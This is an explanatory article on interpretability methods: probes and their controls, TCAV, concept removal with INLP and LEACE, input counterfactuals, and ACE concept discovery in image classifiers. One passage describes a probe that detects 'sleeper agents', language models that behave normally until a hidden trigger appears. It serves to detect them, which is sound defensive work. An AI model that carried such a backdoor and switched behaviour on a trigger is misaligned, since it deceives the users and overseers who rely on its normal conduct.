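# Discovering the concepts a model relies on, and choosing which concepts to probe

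## What are concepts and probes, and why must the concept be chosen first?

Concept discovery is the search for the human-understandable properties that a trained machine-learning model has learned from its data, especially those that drive its outputs. It is part of interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. The researcher starts with a model, usually a classifier, and a body of data without labels identifying the properties. In probing, another widely used interpretability method, the researcher instead starts by naming a property, such as "this word is an adjective", and then tests whether the model's internal numbers encode it.

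Both methods exist because nobody writes a neural network's inner workings by hand. Training adjusts millions of weights until the outputs fit the examples, and the finished model may classify well without anyone knowing what it relies on. A classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative might rely on the reviewers' adjectives or on the name of a director whose films the training reviews happened to praise, and its test score could be much the same either way.

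### A classifier in two stages

A trained classifier f turns an input x into a prediction. An investigator can choose any layer at which to split the network into two stages, so that f(x) = g(h(x)). The first stage, h, turns the input into activations, the numbers that the chosen layer computes. The second stage, g, turns those activations into the prediction. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) makes the same split between a bottom and a top part of the network. In the base version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, each layer computes 768 numbers per word.

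A concept is a property of inputs that a person could name, such as "striped" for pictures or "negative wording" for reviews. Formally, it is a function c that gives each input a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the property is present. For the concept "adjective", c is 1 for "dull" in "a dull film" and 0 for "film".

The literature uses the term "concept" more loosely. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat a concept as a qualitative characteristic that an input may or may not have, and they specify it with a description in ordinary language. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, treat it as a group of words that share some linguistic relation. The gap between a description and a group of examples is an old problem in philosophy, which Räz (2023) applies to neural networks in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in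 deep neural networks*. A set of examples fixes which things fall under a concept, but more than one meaning fits the same set. Räz points out that where a person sees an aeroplane, a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from activations. To build one, the investigator collects a probe dataset (inputs with labels for the concept), runs the inputs through h, and trains the probe on the resulting activations while the original model stays frozen. The commonest form is linear:

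p(x) = σ(w·h(x) + b)

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training picks w and b so that p(x) comes close to c(x). The score for the concept rises in the direction of w, so w can serve as a concept vector, a direction in activation space that stands for the concept. Kim and colleagues popularized this idea for image models in 2018 as the "concept activation vector". They fed a network pictures with and without stripes, fitted a linear classifier to the activations, and took the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Lee and colleagues report that others instead average the activations of the positive examples, because the choice of random counterexamples affects the boundary. The vector therefore depends on the examples and the fitting method, so a concept has no single true vector.

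### What a probe's accuracy shows

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) illustrates the method with a sentiment classifier and a part-of-speech probe. The classifier labels a text "positive" or "negative". The probe takes activations from the middle of the classifier and predicts whether each word is a noun, a verb, an adjective and so on. In Belinkov's notation, g is the probe, not the second stage of the model.

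Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, ran this experiment. They took three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and trained each further on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews with sentiment labels. They then fitted linear probes for part of speech, with labels from the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of English. In one test they ranked the models' individual neurons by their weight in the probe and retrained the probe on only the top 5% or only the bottom 5%. The accuracies, in percent, were these:

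| Model | Top 5%, before sentiment training | Top 5%, after | Bottom 5%, before | Bottom 5%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.0 | 95.9 | 94.9 | 94.2 |
| RoBERTa | 96.7 | 95.6 | 95.3 | 60.4 |
| XLNet | 96.5 | 95.0 | 91.2 | 35.2 |

A simple probe can still read part of speech from the activations of all three sentiment classifiers about as well as before. In RoBERTa and XLNet, though, the information is now concentrated in fewer neurons. In probes on single layers, accuracy held up to about layer 9 for BERT but started to fall as early as layer 5 for the other two models.

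To show that a model encodes a concept, a probe's accuracy needs a comparison. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8, which means little until it is compared with, for instance, a probe on a randomly initialised copy of the model, since even random activations retain a good deal of information about the input. The probe may also have learned the task itself instead of reading the concept from the activations. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 giving the words random labels, training the same probe on those, and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. They called the difference "selectivity". It tends to be high for linear probes and low for more complex ones, which suggests that the complex ones partly memorise. Durrani and colleagues used linear probes and computed selectivity, so their figures are fairly good evidence of encoding.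 Low probe accuracy is harder to interpret, since the concept may be absent or may be encoded in a form that the probe is too simple to pick up.

The probe's score does not show whether the model relies on the concept, that is, whether changing the concept's representation would change the prediction. The probe takes h(x) as input and does not use g. Suppose that g only computes a weighted sum u·h(x) and calls the review positive if the sum is above zero. If the concept vector w is perpendicular to u, then adding any multiple of w to the activations changes the probe's output but does not change the sum, because u·w = 0. The probe could be right every time about a concept that has no effect on the prediction.

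This can happen in practice. BERT encoded part of speech before it was trained on sentiment, so what the probe finds afterwards may be left over from the earlier training. Belinkov also cites his work with Ravichander and Hovy, in which a property had the same value in every example of the task's training data. The property therefore could not help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the activations.

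Durrani and colleagues ran one experiment on the model itself. Removing the top six layers of RoBERTa barely changed its sentiment accuracy (92.2% to 92.0%), while removing the bottom six, which hold the linguistic information, cut it to 83.7%. They connect this loss with the missing linguistic knowledge. That may be right, but the bottom six layers compute many things besides part of speech, and the experiment removes them all at once. They left a proper causal analysis to future work. Such tests now exist, and most of them intervene on the activations and observe how the output changes.

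Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They accept a probe as evidence that a model encodes a property and as a source of hypotheses for causal tests, but not as evidence that the model uses the property. Evidence of encoding is enough for an alarm, which only has to go off at the right time, but not for explaining why a classifier decides as it does. As an example of the first use, they describe a probe by MacDiarmid and colleagues for "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The probe's direction came from a few generic pairs of prompts in which the model answers yes or no to a question about whether it is doing something dangerous. With no example of the trigger, the probe separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly (an AUROC above 99%,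 where 50% is chance).

### Why the list comes first

So far, we have taken the concept "part of speech" as given. Belinkov argues that probing requires choosing a concept in advance. A probe learns from pairs of activations and labels, so someone must decide what the labels mean before the first measurement. He sees two consequences.

Probing follows the available annotation. Linguists have spent decades tagging English text for parts of speech and syntax, so those are the properties that researchers probe. *Conditional probing* (2021), a typical case, covers five properties of English text: two versions of part-of-speech tags, grammatical dependency labels, named entities and sentiment. Because the datasets already existed, nobody had to argue that these were the five properties that matter most to the model.

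The investigator also has to decide beforehand which properties seem relevant to the model's task, and Belinkov warns that this can bias the conclusions. Suppose an investigator studying the film-review classifier believes that adjectives carry sentiment, so they probe for part of speech and get 95% accuracy. The probe could get the same result even if the model relied on directors' names, so the result doesn't show that the model judges reviews by their grammar and vocabulary. The experiment could not reveal the role of directors' names because it tested only for part of speech. A later causal test could show that the model does not rely on part of speech, but it would not identify what the model does rely on.

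Räz makes a related point about network dissection, a method that matches single neurons in image models against a fixed set of labelled concepts. He compares it to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument, that the best of the explanations people have thought of may still be a bad one. Similarly, a neuron's best match can be wrong because the right concept was not in the set. Kim and colleagues avoid the fixed set by letting users supply their own example images, but users must still think of the concept.

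The part of Belinkov's argument about annotation has weakened in the five years since, because language models can now write labelled examples for almost any concept that someone can describe. In a 2025 evaluation that Peng and colleagues discuss, Wu and colleagues started from a list of 500 concepts and generated texts with and without each one, which requires no treebank. But the concepts still came from a list, and a longer list makes it more likely, but not certain, that the right concept is included.

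Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probing can only identify concepts that someone was already looking for and had defined precisely enough to produce good data, so it will not reveal unexpected ones. Their review also gives reasons to think models use unexpected concepts. Image models have recognised elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Someone listing concepts for a fish classifier would include fins, scales and perhaps water, but probably not fingers, even though fingers are easy to name and label.

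### Starting from the model

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two ways to study a network. An investigator can propose concepts and look for the parts of the network that correspond to them, as in probing, or break the network's computation into parts and then ask what each part does. Peng and colleagues describe the concept as an input to a probing task and an output of a discovery task. An "unknown" concept, in their usage, can be a familiar one whose relevance the researcher has not yet recognized. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that surprise in a headline predicts how many people click on it.

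Largely the same research group has studied the sentiment classifier both with and without probes. A year after their probing study, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, grouped the word activations of a sentiment-trained BERT into 600 clusters per layer by similarity, and only then compared the clusters with known categories. In the final layers, fewer than 5% of the clusters matched a part of speech. Many had instead become positive or negative, meaning that at least 95% of their words came from sentences with that label. BERT without the sentiment training had no such clusters.

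The probing study had already found that part of speech fades in the upper layers, but it had no probe that could identify what replaced it. This gives some support for starting from the model, but only to a limited extent. It is unsurprising that a sentiment classifier ends up grouping words by sentiment, and the researchers recognised the pattern by comparing the clusters with the task's labels, which were categories they already had. Clusters, like probes, are also only evidence of what a model encodes and do not by themselves establish that the model relies on it.

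Dalvi and colleagues offer a better test of how much a ready-made list misses, because they studied a version of BERT that hadn't been trained for any particular task. They share Belinkov's objection to pre-defined concepts and add that choosing them introduces human bias. Of 1,000 clusters in BERT's last layer, about 30% matched a part-of-speech tag and 23% a pattern of capitalisation. No other set of categories they tried matched more than 10%. Part-of-speech tags also fail to distinguish a cluster of percentages from a cluster of sums of money, because both consist of decimal numbers, which are tagged "cardinal number".

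When Dalvi and colleagues merged the tags into nine broad classes, the share rose from 30% to 50%. Part of the mismatch therefore comes from how fine the tags are, and the 30% should not be read as the share of BERT that grammar explains. The 30% is also consistent with the 96% that the probes reached on BERT. A linear probe needs only some direction that separates the tags, even if that direction accounts for little of the overall variation. Clustering depends on whatever makes activations lie close together or far apart, so a model can encode a concept in a way that a probe reads easily without being organised around that concept.

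Starting from the model still requires a human choice, because clusters come without names. Dalvi and colleagues had three annotators examine 279 clusters, and the annotators found a meaning in 243 and none in the other 36. The researchers say BERT may have learned relations in those 36 that people cannot grasp. The investigator therefore names concepts after the experiment, with the model's clusters to look at, rather than before it.

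Discovery does not make probes redundant either. Peng and colleagues concede that a plain classifier on the activations is hard to beat when someone can already name the concept. They cite a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 text-classification tasks, in which classifiers built on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a popular discovery tool, did no better than classifiers built directly on the activations. Probes are good at testing a named concept, but they cannot produce the name. Belinkov knew of only one attempt to use a probe to find categories that were not specified in advance. This leaves open whether a search through the model can supply the list of concepts that probes should test.

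## How can one tell whether a model relies on a concept?

A researcher still has to test which concepts on a list the model relies on, wherever the list comes from. Probes and clusters show only that the model encodes a concept, so the researcher also has to use the second stage of the model, g, or change something and see how the prediction changes. However, most such tests start from a probe, so the probe's errors carry over into their results.

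### Controls on the probe

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) compared the accuracy of part-of-speech probes on real labels and on random ones. They called the gap selectivity. For the random labels, they gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag for every occurrence, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising each word's tag.

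On activations from ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its 0.1-point gain on real parts of speech is therefore poor evidence that it reads more grammar from the model. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first.

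Two later papers criticise this control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags make the task unnatural, because a word like "love" is always a noun or always a verb, and memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared. Other experiments suggested the opposite, and the paper questions whether random labels guarantee that the score comes from the probe alone.

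It seems better to design the control around a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well using only the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers of interest beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

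In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which probes recovered a property that could not help with the task. They built "control datasets" from MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For tense, they kept 69,652 training pairs with both main verbs in the past tense. They trained the same networks on this set and on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, and probed both versions.

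For one recurrent network, the tense probe was 82.79% accurate after past-tense training and 82.93% accurate after mixed training, where guessing gives 50%. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the network started with. When the network started with random vectors instead, accuracy fell to 63.07% and 63.75%, still above chance and about equal. In an artificial task about whether two strings begin with the same letter, Ravichander and colleagues inserted an irrelevant "c" into half the strings at random. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. Smaller networks encoded it less, so networks may encode irrelevant information partly because they have spare capacity.

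A control dataset requires training a new model, so it cannot settle what an existing classifier relies on.

### TCAV: the slope of the prediction along a concept vector

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, bring the second stage into the test. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), works as follows for the concept "striped" and the class "zebra":

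1. Fit a concept vector, as described earlier, to pictures of striped things and a batch of random pictures, and scale it to length 1. Call it v; it points towards the striped examples. For some concepts, 30 pictures were enough.
2. For each zebra picture x, compute the directional derivative S(x) = ∇g_zebra(h(x))·v, where g_zebra is the zebra score before the network turns its scores into probabilities. S(x) is positive if a tiny step towards "striped" raises the zebra score.
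3. Divide the number of zebra pictures with a positive S(x) by the number of all zebra pictures. The result is the TCAV score.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5 on average.

Suppose that the layer has only two units, the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8), and the class has four pictures:

| Picture | Gradient of the class score | Derivative along the concept vector |
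|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| C | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 |
| D | (0.5, −1) | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 |

Two of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.5. A meaningless concept, whose vector is fitted between two random sets of pictures, would also score 0.5 on average. This is because swapping the two sets reverses the vector and the sign of every derivative, which turns a score of s into 1 − s.

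In the example, scores that stayed around 0.5 would fail the significance test, although moving along the concept vector changes the class score for every picture. The average derivative is 0.175 because the two increases outweigh the two decreases, but the score depends only on the derivatives' signs. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that includes their size.

The score can also make a weak concept look important. If g is a weighted sum u·h(x), the derivative is u·v for every picture, so the score can only be 0 or 1. A concept with a tiny positive effect then gets the same score of 1 as a concept that decides the prediction. The repeated runs protect against unstable vectors, but the score still does not measure how much the concept matters.

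A derivative also describes only the effect of a very small change. Suppose a zebra score rises with the activation s along "striped" until s reaches 1 and is flat after that. For a picture with s = 3, the derivative is zero, yet removing the stripes (s = 0) would lower the score. This matters for TCAV because it measures the slope on pictures of the class, where the concept is often already strong. A slope along one vector doesn't show how two concepts work together either. TCAV scores each concept separately, unlike importance measures based on Shapley values, which divide credit among a set of concepts.

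Kim and colleagues checked TCAV on networks where they knew roughly which concept mattered more. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then tested each network on images without captions to see whether it used the picture or the caption. All four recognised cabs mainly by the picture, and TCAV gave the picture concept a high score. For cucumbers, the picture concept's score rose along with accuracy on the uncaptioned images. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, identified the more important concept only 52% of the time.

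That is fairly good evidence that TCAV can rank two known candidates. It is less informative about a concept vector that also contains a correlated feature, such as grassland in pictures of striped animals, because the vector would point towards both. The same caution applies to ACE, which discovers concepts in images and ranks them by their TCAV scores.

### Removing a concept

Instead of calculating the effect of a tiny change, a researcher can remove the concept from the activations and run the rest of the model. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT and measured how well it still predicted words. They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP). For a yes/no concept, INLP fits a linear probe with a weight vector w of length 1 and subtracts the part of each activation that lies along it:

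h′ = h − (w·h)w

The first probe now gives the same output for every input. A new probe might still find the concept along another direction, so INLP fits one to h′, removes its direction too, and continues until no probe does better than guessing the commonest label. Any edit can hurt a model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. Four of their six properties gave these results, in percent except for the number of directions:

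| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy before | After random removal | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76 (11) | 738 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 7.05 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92 (32) | 264 | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
| Named entity | 94 (86) | 133 | 94.00 | 92.56 | 83.14 |
| Start of a phrase | 85 (59) | 36 | 94.00 | 93.75 | 94.21 |

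The probe can detect the start of a phrase far better than guessing, but removing that information does no harm. Elazar and colleagues conclude that high probe accuracy does not mean that later parts of the network use the information. They also found almost no rank correlation (about 0.09) between probe accuracy and the loss after removal, but six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated. The losses are not comparable either, because removing 738 of BERT's 768 directions makes it fail almost completely, even when the directions are random.

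A null result applies only to the layer and task tested. In the experiment on phrases, BERT could see the word it was supposed to predict, and the removal affected only the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.19%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.27%. Removal had the largest effect in the middle layers, so BERT may use phrase boundaries early on and then retain them without using them.

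An average drop in accuracy can also hide large differences between inputs. When the word was masked, removing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy from 42.91% to 34.26% on nouns, but from 78.01% to 4.28% on conjunctions. In one sentence, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate".

### Changing a concept instead of removing it

Two years earlier, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) had obtained a much more favourable result for probes in *Under the Hood*. They studied a recurrent language model that has to choose between verb forms, such as "suggests" and "suggest", after a long subject. Their probes predicted from the model's activations whether the verb should be singular or plural. Right after the subject, they paused the model, changed its activations slightly to bring the probe's output closer to the correct answer, and let the model continue.

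The model then chose the correct verb in 85.4% of sentences, up from 78.1%. On nonsense sentences with the same grammar, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 75.6%. Accidental damage can easily lower accuracy, but it is unlikely to raise it by seven points. The gain shows that the model's later computation responds to the directions the probe had found. It does not mean that the experimenters had found a better language model, because they supplied the correct answer.

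This is compatible with the findings of *Amnesic Probing*. A model needs the subject's number to choose the verb form, whereas BERT's last layer may not use phrase starts. Both concepts were readable, but only the interventions could show whether a model used them.

### Why removal can give false alarms

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, object to treating the probe's direction as the concept. A probe uses any feature that helps it separate its examples, including features that are only correlated with the concept. They prove that, under certain conditions, a probe uses correlated features even if the concept's own features are enough for 100% accuracy. A common training goal is to keep the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If a correlated feature helps separate those examples, the probe gives it some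 weight.

To see what follows, take a classifier that predicts a person's profession from activations (m, p). It looks only at the sign of m, and p encodes gender. A clean gender probe would have the direction (0, 1). If profession and gender go together in the probe dataset, the probe might instead settle on w = (0.6, 0.8). Now remove w from the activations of two people in the same profession:

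- (1, 1) becomes (0.16, −0.12).
- (1, 2) becomes (−0.32, 0.24).

Before the removal, the classifier gave both people the same profession. It now gives them different ones, even though they originally differed only in p. The removal made the classifier depend on gender, which it had previously ignored. A researcher who saw the predictions change would wrongly conclude that the classifier had already relied on gender.

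Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers built on RoBERTa. They trained each classifier on examples with a single value of the concept, so that it could not learn to use the concept, and then applied INLP. On MultiNLI, removing negation words reduced the classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation between negation and the label except zero. On two sets of tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60% under the same conditions. In all these cases, amnesic probing would have indicated that the classifier relied on the concept.

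The possibility that INLP removes more than the intended concept is a strong objection to positive results, such as the large loss when Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech. Comparing with random directions does not answer it, because removing a random direction will seldom affect the features that the task needs. The null result on phrase starts is less affected. If INLP removed too much and BERT still predicted words equally well, the case that the last layer did not need phrase starts is even stronger.

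Elazar and colleagues' second control helps somewhat. After the removal, they gave the true labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech (97.26%), but only to 73.78% for dependency labels, so removing the dependency labels had also removed other information. But a full recovery doesn't prove that only the labels were removed, because retraining may teach the output layer to use labels that the original model ignored.

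Kumar and colleagues recommend running the removal on a classifier known not to use the concept and checking whether the classifier changes. Their MultiNLI result suggests that balancing the probe dataset, so that the concept is not correlated with the task label, should also help. Balancing may not be enough, since INLP eventually destroyed the classifier at every level of correlation on their synthetic text.

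### More careful removal

One response has been to change the activations less. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest edit that leaves no covariance between the activations and the concept. For a yes/no concept, this makes the average activation the same with and without the concept. If the label c of each input is known, the edit becomes

h′ = h − (c − c̄)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where c̄ is the average label and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without the concept. For a yes/no concept the general version removes at most one direction (after rescaling the activations), as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, whereas INLP removed 36 for phrase starts. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes this kind of removal for amnesic probing.

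Even a small edit can remove the wrong information. If most striped animals in the probe dataset stand on grass, the difference μ₁ − μ₀ contains grass as well. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) addresses this problem with SPLINCE, a method that blocks every linear probe for the concept while preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label. This is useful for building a fair classifier that still works, but riskier for testing reliance. A spurious feature correlates with the label by definition, so preserving that covariance could hide part of the drop in performance that removing the feature would cause.

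An experiment can also remove too little. *Refit the Probe* (2026) finds that after the common shortcut of deleting only a single probe's direction, a new probe can still read the concept. The effect on the model therefore doesn't show whether it needs the concept. Removing the whole subspace that linear probes could read revealed that performance did depend on it. The paper recommends fitting a new probe after every removal, before interpreting the loss.

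Even then, the concept may remain in a nonlinear form. Stronger interventions could remove that too, but *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that they may do more collateral damage. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes a single score for both concerns. An intervention's reliability is 2TP/(T + P), where T is how thoroughly it changes the target concept and P is how well it preserves other concepts, both from 0 to 1. An intervention that does nothing preserves everything (P = 1) but has T = 0, so it scores zero.

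*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) used this measure to compare four interventions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, and its own method did best on most of the tests. However, it measures side effects with further probes, so correlated features can also distort the evaluation.

Some recent papers require stronger evidence before claiming that a model relies on a concept. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) requires that the model encode the concept, that the loss from removing it be significantly above zero after correction for multiple tests, and that this loss exceed the loss from a random removal. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses random removals that take away as much of the activations as the real ones do. It also tests whether the damage is specific to tasks that involve the concept, and found that it was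 in 8 of 11 checks.

### What recent interventions have found

Newer experiments confirm that a model can encode a concept without relying on it, and that the reverse can also happen. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small models that process nested brackets. Probes could read three variables from these models: nesting depth, distance, and which open bracket must be closed next. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect, but blocking attention to the bracket that must be closed next made performance collapse. The comparison is slightly uneven because the experimenters tested the last variable with a different intervention, but the task has the advantage that its correct mechanism is known.

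*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse case in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the activations at the objects affected the count, although probes could read the count from them only weakly. A plausible explanation is that each object contributes to the total but none encodes it. In the final layers, probes read the count well, but changing the activations had no effect. Elazar and colleagues treat chance-level probe accuracy as a sign that the model cannot use the property, but the middle-layer results suggest caution about low scores.

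A model can still rely on the direction a probe finds. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) deleted one such direction, which changed a language model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. It then looked for the same effect among the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder. Deleting the 16 features that best matched the probe's direction changed behaviour on 6.8% of statements, while deleting 16 chosen for both their match and their gradient effect on the output changed it on 12.1%. Deleting random features changed it on 0.7%. Similarity to a probe's direction is therefore some guide to what the model relies on, but also using the gradient finds features with considerably more effect.

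### Changing the concept in the input

The most direct test leaves the activations alone. It compares the model's output for two inputs that differ only in the concept, and averages the difference over many pairs:

effect of c = average of f(x with c) − f(x without c)

A researcher can measure a concept's causal effect on the output by changing the concept in the input and seeing how the output changes. For the film-review classifier, they could replace one director's name with another and see whether the predicted sentiment changes. This test uses no probe, so correlated features in the probe dataset cannot mislead the researcher. Kumar and colleagues used such a test for sentence length in synthetic text. In one case, they used INLP to remove the concept from the classifier's representation and stopped when the classifier's accuracy began to drop. Changing the length then shifted the predicted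 probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal.

It is difficult to change only one concept at a time. A director's name may also suggest a genre or a decade, and it is unclear which words to edit to change the gender of a tweet's author. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) avoids editing by matching existing inputs whose labels differ in only one concept. It also measures the effect of inactive concepts, which should be close to zero. Matching works only if the labels cover every relevant difference between the inputs.

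*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for methods that estimate such effects, applies LEACE only to its disease-detection data, because removing a concept from the activations has a clear meaning when the concept can be absent, as a symptom can. Gender and occupation instead change from one value to another, and researchers want to compare those values with each other, not with "no occupation". *Inference Dynamics* (2026) adds that, in image classifiers, successful linear removal of a cue does not by itself prove that the cue has stopped influencing the decision.

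| Test | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with a control task | The probe does more than memorise labels | That the model uses what the probe reads |
| Control dataset | A model can encode a property that is useless for its task | What an existing model relies on |
| TCAV | A small step along the concept vector tends to raise or lower the class score | The size of the effect, the result of a large change, or that the vector contains only the concept |
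| Removal, with a loss | The model needs something among the removed directions | That it needs the concept and not a correlated feature |
| Removal, without a loss | The output does not need the linearly readable concept at that layer, if a refitted probe fails | That the model makes no use of it elsewhere or in nonlinear form |
| Changing the activations | The model's later computation responds to the changed directions | That they contain only the concept |
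| Changing the input | The concept affects the output, if nothing else changed | Where and how the model represents it |

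## How are concepts found by grouping similar pieces of input?

Every test in the previous section starts with a concept that someone has already named. To find candidates without naming them first, a researcher can cut inputs into pieces, group the pieces that produce similar activations, and look at what each group has in common. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, did this for image classifiers with a method called ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation). They wanted the concepts to meet three requirements:

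- Meaningfulness: each example means something on its own, and different people see a similar meaning in it. A single pixel fails this, but a patch of stripes passes.
- Coherency: examples of a concept look like each other and unlike examples of other concepts.
- Importance: the class prediction would not be correct without the concept.

### How ACE works

ACE needs a trained classifier and some pictures of one class. Ghorbani and colleagues used Inception-V3, a widely used image classifier, and 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the collection of photographs on which it was trained. For each class they took 50 training pictures and proceeded as follows:

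1. Cut each picture into 15 segments, then again into 50 and into 80. Large segments tend to contain whole objects, and small ones contain parts, textures and colours.
2. Enlarge each segment to the size of a full picture, run it through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Group the segments with K-means, an algorithm that places K centres among the activations, assigns each segment to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its segments, and repeats. They used K = 25.
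4. Keep the 40 segments closest to each centre, and drop clusters that are too small or come from too few pictures.
5. Treat each remaining cluster as the example pictures for a concept vector and compute its TCAV score for the class.

The fourth step discards most of the segments. Fifty pictures yield about 50 × (15 + 50 + 80) = 7,250 segments, and ACE keeps at most 25 × 40 = 1,000 of them. It keeps a cluster if the segments come from more than half of the pictures, if they come from more than a quarter and number over 50, or if they number over 100. (These sizes presumably refer to the clusters before trimming.) These rules are meant to remove accidents, such as a patch of grass that appears in one picture of a police van. But they would also remove a shortcut that appears in only five of the 50 pictures, unless those five yielded more than 100 segments of it. ACE is therefore better at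 finding what is common in a class than at finding a rare cue that decides a few predictions.

### What ACE found in Inception-V3

Thirty people took part in tests of whether ACE's concepts were coherent and meaningful. In the first test, they picked the odd one out from sets of six segments. They were right on 99% of the questions about ACE's concepts and 97% of those about hand-labelled concepts. Because both scores are nearly perfect, the test shows that ACE's clusters are coherent but can't show that they are more coherent than the hand-labelled concepts.

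The participants also compared four segments from one cluster with four random segments from the same class, and chose the cluster as the more meaningful set 95.6% of the time. They agreed less when describing the cluster in one word, with 56% on average using the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Räz describes this problem, in which several meanings fit the same examples. It matters for probing because a probe dataset for "person" would differ from one for "face".

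The third requirement, importance, is stricter than what TCAV measures, since a concept can have a positive slope without being necessary. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore added and removed concepts in 1,000 new pictures, starting with those that had the highest TCAV scores. Adding the top five concepts was enough to come within 80% of the original accuracy. Removing them made the network misclassify over 80% of the pictures it had classified correctly. This test changes the input, so it does not depend on the concept vectors being clean. However, five concepts can cover much of a picture, and blanking out a large area would hurt most classifiers. The result is therefore better evidence that the five concepts matter as a group than that they are ranked correctly.

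They also pasted examples of a class's top four concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly for 20 of the classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be correct 0.1% of the time. The network can therefore recognize many classes from the right patches even when they are not in their usual arrangement.

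Many of the highly ranked concepts are unsurprising. For example, the word "Police" matters for recognizing police vans, but not the asphalt under them. For the class "basketball", however, the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. Jerseys are a spurious feature, since a basketball can appear without one, but Ghorbani and colleagues found them in 48 of the 50 training pictures they looked at. Collages with jerseys also seemed to be enough for the network to predict "basketball", which supports the TCAV ranking with a different kind of evidence. Measuring how much the network relies on the jersey would require pictures that differ only in the jersey.

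### Where ACE can go wrong

The segments come from a fast algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels by colour. It can split an object in two or put several things into one segment. Ghorbani and colleagues accepted this because better segmentation methods were slower and mostly worked at only one resolution. Some clusters were incoherent as a result, but none ranked among the top five for any class.

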